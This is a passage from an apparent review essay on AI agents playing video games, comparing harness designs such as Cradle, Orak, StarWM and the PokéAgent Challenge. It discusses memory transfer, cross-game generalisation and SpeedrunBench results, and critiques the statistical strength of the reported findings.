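GPT-4V itself had gained about as much from the same memory, which doubled its success on stone tasks and raised it almost ninefold on diamond tasks in the ablation described earlier. The memory was evidently not tailored to GPT-4V. This is unsurprising, because the recipes are true for any model and the agent collected them during free exploration with only its controller running. The experiment shows that several models can use the same stored facts, but it is weaker evidence that one model can learn from another's experience.

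A robotics study tests that more closely. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot and rewrote a short text memory after each practice attempt. The memory contained lessons on procedure, recognising when a task is complete and recovering from errors. The model's instructions were to treat measured coordinates as evidence about one scene, not as commands to repeat in the next.

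Yao and colleagues then froze the memory and tested the robot in 510 scenes it had not practised on, although some had a familiar arrangement of objects. Success rose from 46.7 percent without the memory to 81.7 percent with it. They also gave the unchanged memory to weaker models, which then performed better. The lessons in the memory came from GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so in this case the weaker models did learn from another model's experience.

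The benefit of reusing a memory varies a great deal between models. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a memory developed with one mid-sized model and given unchanged to others. On simulated customer service for a shop, the smallest model gained 13.4 percentage points, while three larger ones showed no measurable gain. On another benchmark, the smallest model showed no gain, while the two largest open models gained 13.5 and 16.6 points.

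Models also gain little on tasks they already do well. Claude Opus 5 improved by 15.6 points on the shop tasks but by only one point on airline tasks, where it had succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time. In Slay the Spire 2, Gemini's memory raised Qwen's average score and lowered DeepSeek's, though with only five games per condition. A memory that helps one model therefore needs to be tested again on each new model, by comparing results with and without it.

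### New maps and opponents in StarCraft II

StarWM, the model that predicts a StarCraft II match five seconds ahead, carries over only what is in its weights. Zhang and colleagues trained it on matches against Lv6 and Lv7 opponents on the map Flat64, then tested its predictions, without further training, on five matches against Lv5 opponents on the map Flat128.

The table gives StarWM's error as a percentage of the error from copying the current observation, because some matches change more than others in five seconds. A value below 100 is an improvement over copying.

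| Prediction | Original map, Lv6 and Lv7 | New map, Lv5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | 39% | 42% |
| Progress of construction and training | 2% | 1% |
| Positions of own units and buildings | 41% | 48% |
| Positions of enemy units and buildings | 112% | 121% |

StarWM's predictions about its own side were almost as accurate on the new map, probably because a building needs the same resources and build time on any map. The same hand-written bot also played the agent's side in both sets of matches, so StarWM was predicting the results of familiar kinds of decision. Its predictions about the enemy were worse than copying on the original map and slightly worse again on the new one.

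Five matches are a small sample, even though Zhang and colleagues cut them into 2,969 overlapping examples. They also changed the map and the opponent together, so their separate effects are unknown. Both sides still played Terran, and Lv5 is a weaker setting of the same built-in opponent, not a player with an unfamiliar style.

Zhang and colleagues did play full matches against Lv5, but on the original map. With Qwen3-8B making the decisions, the agent won 2 of 20 matches with StarWM and none without it, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p \approx 0.49$). The gain with Qwen3-32B was larger, but with both models the agent that used StarWM also had the written checklist, so we can't tell from these matches whether StarWM's weights transferred to the new opponent.

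## What carries over from one game to another

StarWM's forecasts of its own side held up on a second map, but both maps were in StarCraft II. Carrying over to a different game can mean three things. The same harness design may work there after someone adapts it. Something the agent stored in the first game, such as a skill or a lesson, may help it in the second. Or training a model on some games may improve its play in games it wasn't trained on.

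These claims need different evidence. A loop that observes, plans and acts can run in almost any game, even if the recipes and moves in its memory are useless there. The papers that introduced Optimus-1, VARP and AVA each tested the agent in only one game, so they can't support the second or third claim. Chen and colleagues later ran VARP in Sekiro as a comparison for CombatVLA, and its success rate fell sharply, but they tested the whole agent, not its stored moves alone.

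### Cradle and the screen as a common interface

*Cradle* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the first claim with an agent that receives only video of the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Nearly every program can be used this way, so the agent needs no special access to a game's code.

The harness records the screen at two frames per second while an action runs. GPT-4o then goes through the basic modules that VARP later borrowed, which range from judging whether the action worked to retrieving or writing a skill. It also fills in details such as how long to hold a key. The harness keeps a running summary of past events. In the farming game Stardew Valley, GPT-4o could not recognise a ripe parsnip by sight, but the summary recorded how many days it had watered the plant, which helped it judge when to harvest.

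Tan and colleagues ran this design in four commercial games, usually five times per task:

| Game | Task | Result | Game paused while the model thinks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2 (western) | Follow a companion | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Red Dead Redemption 2 | Protect a companion in a fight at night | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Stardew Valley | Grow and harvest a parsnip | 4 of 5 | Yes |
| Stardew Valley | Buy seeds in town and return | 1 of 5 | Yes |
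| Dealer's Life 2 (pawn shop) | Run the shop for a week | 39.6% average profit | No |
| Cities: Skylines (city building) | Supply the city with enough water | 1 of 5 | No |

The same design can clearly operate very different games, but two of the headline results are weaker than they sound. Tan and colleagues say Cradle can create a city of a thousand people. Its cities averaged 450 residents without human help and 850 when a person made up to three corrections, such as connecting water pipes. The city that passed 1,000 did so after a person had connected its pipes. They also say Cradle can complete 40-minute missions in Red Dead Redemption 2. These missions consist of 13 tasks, which the agent could retry from checkpoints. It succeeded in one run out of five on each of two tasks, the night fight and an indoor search for supplies, so it would rarely complete both at the first attempt.

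Cradle also operated ordinary software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks, it succeeded on 7.8 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for GPT-4o alone. That is about ten more tasks, eight of them in professional software. The two scores were identical in office work, the largest category. Tan and colleagues credit the overall gain to the reflection module, which recognised impossible tasks and helped the agent correct its mistakes.

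Removing modules had a larger effect in the games. An agent with reflection and a record of past events, but without Cradle's task inference and skill memory, followed the first companion every time but never hitched a horse or harvested a parsnip. The full agent did each in four runs out of five. For either task alone, this difference is barely significant at the 5% level ($p \approx 0.048$), but the two together are stronger evidence.

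The modules were general, but much of their content was specific to each environment. Tan and colleagues added different tools for finding objects on the screen in each one, and they supplied some skills ready-made. They credit 15 people with the implementation, experiments and analysis for Red Dead Redemption 2 alone, which gives an idea of the work involved.

Cradle also relied on each game's own instructions to write skills, using on-screen tutorial messages in Red Dead Redemption 2 and the manual for Stardew Valley. With Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-4o, Cradle often misread the messages, wrote incorrect skills and failed every complex task. VARP kept Cradle's basic modules but had to add its own way of writing combat moves, because Black Myth: Wukong shows almost no tutorial messages during a fight.

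### The same modules in twelve games

*Orak* gives a more systematic comparison. It connects language models to 12 games through a common interface and lets researchers switch modules on and off. Two of the games, Super Mario and Street Fighter III, are action games, and the other ten are in the table below.

All the games share a common interface, but the code behind it differs for each game. The researchers chose what the model receives as text and what actions it can take. In Super Mario, Mario runs to the right automatically and the model only decides how high to jump. In StarCraft II, the model picks from 72 commands, and in Minecraft it writes JavaScript. This preparation greatly affects scores. In Stardew Valley, GPT-4o scored 81.4 out of 100 with the text description and zero with only a screenshot.

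The researchers tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B with no extra modules, with reflection, with planning, and with both. Here are the scores for the ten games outside the action genre, where 100 is the maximum:

| Game | GPT-4o, neither | GPT-4o, reflection | GPT-4o, planning | GPT-4o, both | Llama, neither | Llama, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Attorney | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
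| Her Story | 64.2 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 62.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Pokémon Red | 33.3 | 36.1 | 33.3 | 38.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Darkest Dungeon | 93.4 | 85.2 | 82.0 | 91.6 | 47.5 | 57.0 |
| Minecraft | 0 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stardew Valley | 34.5 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 81.4 | 0 | 0 |
| StarCraft II | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Slay the Spire | 24.7 | 41.3 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baba Is You | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
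| 2048 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 37.6 | 39.9 | 40.7 | 54.0 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

The reflection and planning modules together raised GPT-4o's average score by 16.4 points, but nine tenths of the gain came from Minecraft, Stardew Valley and StarCraft II. All three involve gathering resources and using them for a later benefit. GPT-4o did slightly better without either module in Her Story, where the player searches police interviews for clues, and in the turn-based fights of Darkest Dungeon.

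The most useful combination of modules also changed from game to game. In Ace Attorney, a courtroom game, reflection alone raised the score to 85.3, but adding planning brought it back down to 52.8. In StarCraft II, the agent with reflection alone won no matches, while the agent with both reflection and planning won every match. A harness tuned on one game can therefore be a poor choice for the next, even when every module works as intended.

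Most of these scores come from very few runs. The spread of the StarCraft II results implies four matches per version, so the rise from 50% to 100% is a difference between two wins and four, which chance could easily produce ($p \approx 0.43$). In Slay the Spire, the GPT-4o agent scored 36.0 in this test and 23.6 in the main results, though it should be the same agent in both.

*Orak* suggests that extra modules may make prompts too complex for a small model like Llama, but the scores don't really show this. Llama scored zero in five of the ten games whichever modules it used, and its average hardly changed. A safer reading is that a model needs some basic ability in a game before reflection or planning can improve its play.

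The researchers did not remove memory separately, because the agent with both modules already included it. The Minecraft results give a rough indication of what a larger memory adds. The default agent there also looks up facts and keeps a library of skills, as Voyager does, and GPT-4o scored 71 with this agent and 50 without it. All eight open models in the main comparison scored zero with the same agent, including two with at least 70 billion parameters.

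### Whether stored content helps in a second game

Neither Cradle nor *Orak* tests the second claim, because each agent reuses stored content only in the game it came from. Much of that content is useless in other games. A Minecraft recipe doesn't apply in StarCraft II, and a function that dodges four times before striking depends on one boss's timing.

An agent can reuse more of its knowledge in a closely related game, but it also has more chances to misapply it. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori et al., 2026) cites a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of Pokémon and expected to need tea where the version it was playing required soda. The error came from the model's training, but an agent that carried written notes from one version to the other could make the same mistake.

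Work on Pokémon also shows how a design can be reused in new games without its contents. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini became the first AI to complete Pokémon Blue, while people repeatedly improved the harness. It then completed Yellow Legacy, in hard mode, and Crystal, without losing a battle. The paper's newer method automates the improvements by using a separate model call to reread the record of play and rewrite the agent's instructions, memory, skills and specialised sub-agents without restarting the game.

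Karten, in a post also titled *Continual Harness*, applied this design to 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games made to test abstract reasoning. Saved skills supplied 62 percent of the agent's actions. This is good evidence that the design works outside Pokémon, but it doesn't show how much the skills improved the results. The skills also seem to come from earlier play in the same game, not from the other 24.

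General lessons are the most likely to carry over between games. "Save for the second base before buying more soldiers" could apply in many strategy games, and a reminder to check whether an action worked could apply in nearly all of them. But current models can already generate most such advice, so a stored lesson is useful only if it makes the model play better than it would without it.

### Training on some games and playing others

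The third claim concerns the model's weights. *Orak* recorded strong models such as GPT-4o playing all 12 games and kept about 900 examples per game from the highest-scoring runs, divided equally among reflection, planning and action. GPT-4o then reworded each example ten times. To test transfer, *Orak* trained two small Llama models on ten of the games and tested them on the other two, Super Mario and 2048.

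| Model | Super Mario, before | Super Mario, after | 2048, before | 2048, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.8 | 34.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 |

All four scores rose, but the gains are small or uncertain. The larger model's gain on Super Mario is less than one standard error even if each score averages 20 runs, the most that *Orak* used. The gains on 2048 are more likely to be real, but a score of 3 is far from finishing the game, and GPT-4o reached only 5.6. The researchers point out that one of the training games, Baba Is You, also takes place on a grid and uses the same four moves as 2048.

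It is also unclear what the models learned. The researchers found that most of the gain on new levels and characters in games the models had trained on came from producing valid actions more reliably. The same could be true of 2048, because a model that learns to answer in the required format will score higher in an unseen game without understanding it any better.

One result suggests that the quality of play in the examples matters too. Training the 3B model on the best runs raised its Darkest Dungeon score from 87.2 to 92, while training it on the lowest-scoring runs lowered the score to 40. Both sets of examples had the same format, so format can't explain the difference. But Darkest Dungeon was one of the training games, and the researchers report no such comparison for Super Mario or 2048.

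Some of the training carried over to tasks outside games, but only for the 3B model. On the harder version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, it improved from 0 to 12.6 percent, while the 1B model fell from 1.9 percent to 0.

Larger projects train a model on many hours of play and then try it in a new game. The significance of the results depends on what counts as new. The ordinary tests in *SIMA 2* start from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items are familiar. A harder test uses ASKA, which went on sale in June 2024, and Minecraft, with tasks from MineDojo, a set of written instructions. The training data included nothing from either game.

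Minecraft counts as unseen because SIMA 2 had not trained on playing it, but its underlying model, Gemini, had learned a lot about the game from text and images. The researchers chose Minecraft partly to find out how far that knowledge helps. ASKA is a stricter test because much less has been written about it. In both games, the gain from training on other games is the difference in performance between SIMA 2 and the same Gemini model without that training.

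In action role-playing games, skills transfer only partly. Lumine and the model in *3A-VLA* could fight at a basic level at best in games they had not trained on. CombatVLA did better in its three Sekiro fights, but it was compared with people and other agents, not with the same model before training. Moving, aiming and attacking seem to carry over to some extent within a genre, but an agent has to learn each enemy's timing and the route through each level again.

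### The PokéAgent Challenge

A game agent's score depends on both its model and its harness, and until recently few comparisons kept one of them fixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to complete Pokémon Blue and GPT-5 took 6,470 steps to complete Pokémon Red, but the runs used different harnesses and measures. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) tried to make such results comparable through a 2025 competition in which agents raced to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. The route has 15 milestones, and the game keeps running while the agent thinks.

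Frontier models without a harness made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The organisers then ran five models with a single harness of their own, which included a pathfinding tool, a knowledge store, a route plan, and specialised sub-agents for battles, puzzles and reflection. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route.

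| Player | Method | Time (hours:minutes:seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | | 0:18:00 |
| Heatz (winner) | Scripts written by a language model, then trained networks | 0:40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Average human players | | 1:22:05 |
| Anthonys | Language model with path-finding and instructions for seven phases | 1:29:17 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook | 2:04:29 |
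| Organisers' harness | Gemini 3 Flash | About 2:24 on average |
| Organisers' harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6:25 to 20:45 |

With the harness fixed, the choice of model changed the finishing time by a factor of at least 2.7. But a better harness could make up for an older model. Team Deepest finished faster with Gemini 2.5 Flash than the organisers did on average with its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. The team's guidebook contained the kind of advice a human speedrunner would use, such as where to meet the rival and which Pokémon is strong against the first gym leader. Part of the team's lead may be luck, since the comparison is between its competition entry and an average over several runs.

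The organisers also tried three coding harnesses: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These received the map, the player's team and tools for pressing buttons and finding paths, but kept no memory outside the model's context window. They often misjudged their progress in the game. Karten and colleagues conclude that long games need better long-term memory and more detailed plans than coding sessions do. This is plausible, but their own harness also had the specialised sub-agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory or planning.

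In the competition's other track, where agents fight Pokémon battles against each other, general ability only loosely predicted performance. Across 16 models, the rank correlation between standard benchmarks and battle results averaged 0.45 and never exceeded 0.77. Programs based on reinforcement learning or search took the top places. So a new model that is better at mathematics and coding won't necessarily improve as much at Pokémon.

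### SpeedrunBench and newer models

In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma and colleagues tested how quickly models from the summer of 2026 could finish nine games. Every model used the same general-purpose coding harness, OpenCode. In Pokémon Blue, three models reached the first gym badge from screenshots. Claude Opus 5 needed about 160,000 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol about 283,000 and Grok 4.6 about 477,000. The human record is about 40,435 frames, so the fastest model took about four times as long and the slowest nearly twelve times.

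This is a clear change from the PokéAgent results, where harnesses made for coding struggled with the same part of the story. Stronger models are probably one reason, but the tests also differ. Pokémon Blue is older and simpler than Emerald. Fujinuma and colleagues also count frames, which advance only when the agent acts, so a slow model apparently loses no time by thinking.

Most of the benchmark involves no perception. In the offline tests, the agent writes a complete list of button presses, and the harness replays it and reports whether the run reached the goal and how many frames it took. The agent then edits the list and tries again, for 200 turns. In SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario, some agents started from nothing and others from a slow run that already reached the goal in 9,498 frames.

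Starting from the slow run held the agents back. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished in 1,918 frames when it started from nothing, but its best was 9,428 when it started from the slow run. Four other models also did better from nothing. Only GLM 5.2 could not finish without the slow run as an example. An agent that stores the first procedure that works may have a similar problem, because it can spend its effort on small repairs to a bad method.

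Fujinuma and colleagues then changed the harness to let the agent test up to 200 versions of its list per turn before submitting one. Every agent started from the same slow run as before.

| Model | One test per turn | Up to 200 tests per turn |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 8,887 | 2,228 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| Kimi K3 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9,428 | 1,847 |

The extra tests made the agents about four to five times as fast, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7 percent of the human record. The models differed from one another by at most 21 percent in either column, so in this game, being able to try things and keep what worked mattered far more than which of the four models was used. But this testing can take a long time. In Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3 percent of the record after 220,000 tests over about 114 hours. The method also only works because the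 game responds in exactly the same way every time, which an opponent in StarCraft II does not.

Fujinuma and colleagues tested ten models in Pokémon and in Tuxemon, a much less famous open-source game of the same kind, to check whether models do better in games they have read about. The models tried to improve a slow run in each game. Their rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18, and the researchers conclude that results in a popular game don't predict results in an unfamiliar one.

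That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. With only ten models, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. No model improved the Pokémon run by more than 1 percent, so the ranking there depends on tiny differences. In an earlier preprint, Fujinuma and colleagues reported that Kimi K3, which avoided a lost battle, improved that run by 24.4 percent. That improvement did not appear in the later version of the experiment, which suggests that the results vary a great deal between runs or set-ups.

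### Whether stronger models make the harness unnecessary

If $S(m, h)$ is the score of model $m$ with harness $h$, the value of a full harness over a minimal one is

$$G(m) = S(m, h_{\text{full}}) - S(m, h_{\text{minimal}})$$

The harness would become unnecessary if $G$ shrank towards zero as models improved. So far, it is clear only that the second term has grown. In 2025, a frontier model on its own could not play the opening of a Pokémon game. In 2026, three models reached the first badge with a harness made for writing software.

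Better models currently do more with a simple harness, and they often gain more from an elaborate one. In *Orak*, reflection and planning added 0.8 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 16.4 for GPT-4o. In Su and colleagues' Ender Dragon task, a lasting memory helped GPT-6 Astra about twice as much as it helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the LiveCraft tests, still scored more than three times as high on survival with ready-made tools as with a keyboard and mouse.

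As models improve, separate calls for each reasoning step are more likely to disappear from a harness than memory or the chance to test actions. Cradle makes separate model calls to describe the screen, reflect, choose a task and plan. Tan and colleagues expected better models to combine some or all of these steps in one request, which would also save time. Memory and testing should stay useful however well a model reasons, because they give it information it does not have. A model can't deduce where it saw an ore three hours ago if the location is no longer in its context, and it can't know whether a jump succeeds in SuperTux without trying it.

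Heatz, the team that won the PokéAgent race, divided the work differently, between a language model and small neural networks. The language model split the route into sub-goals and wrote a script for each. The team then trained the networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks with reinforcement learning, which led to shorter routes, fewer unnecessary battles and quicker use of menus. The agent took about two and a half times as many actions as Deepest's but needed a third of the time, because it did not have to wait for a large model before each action.
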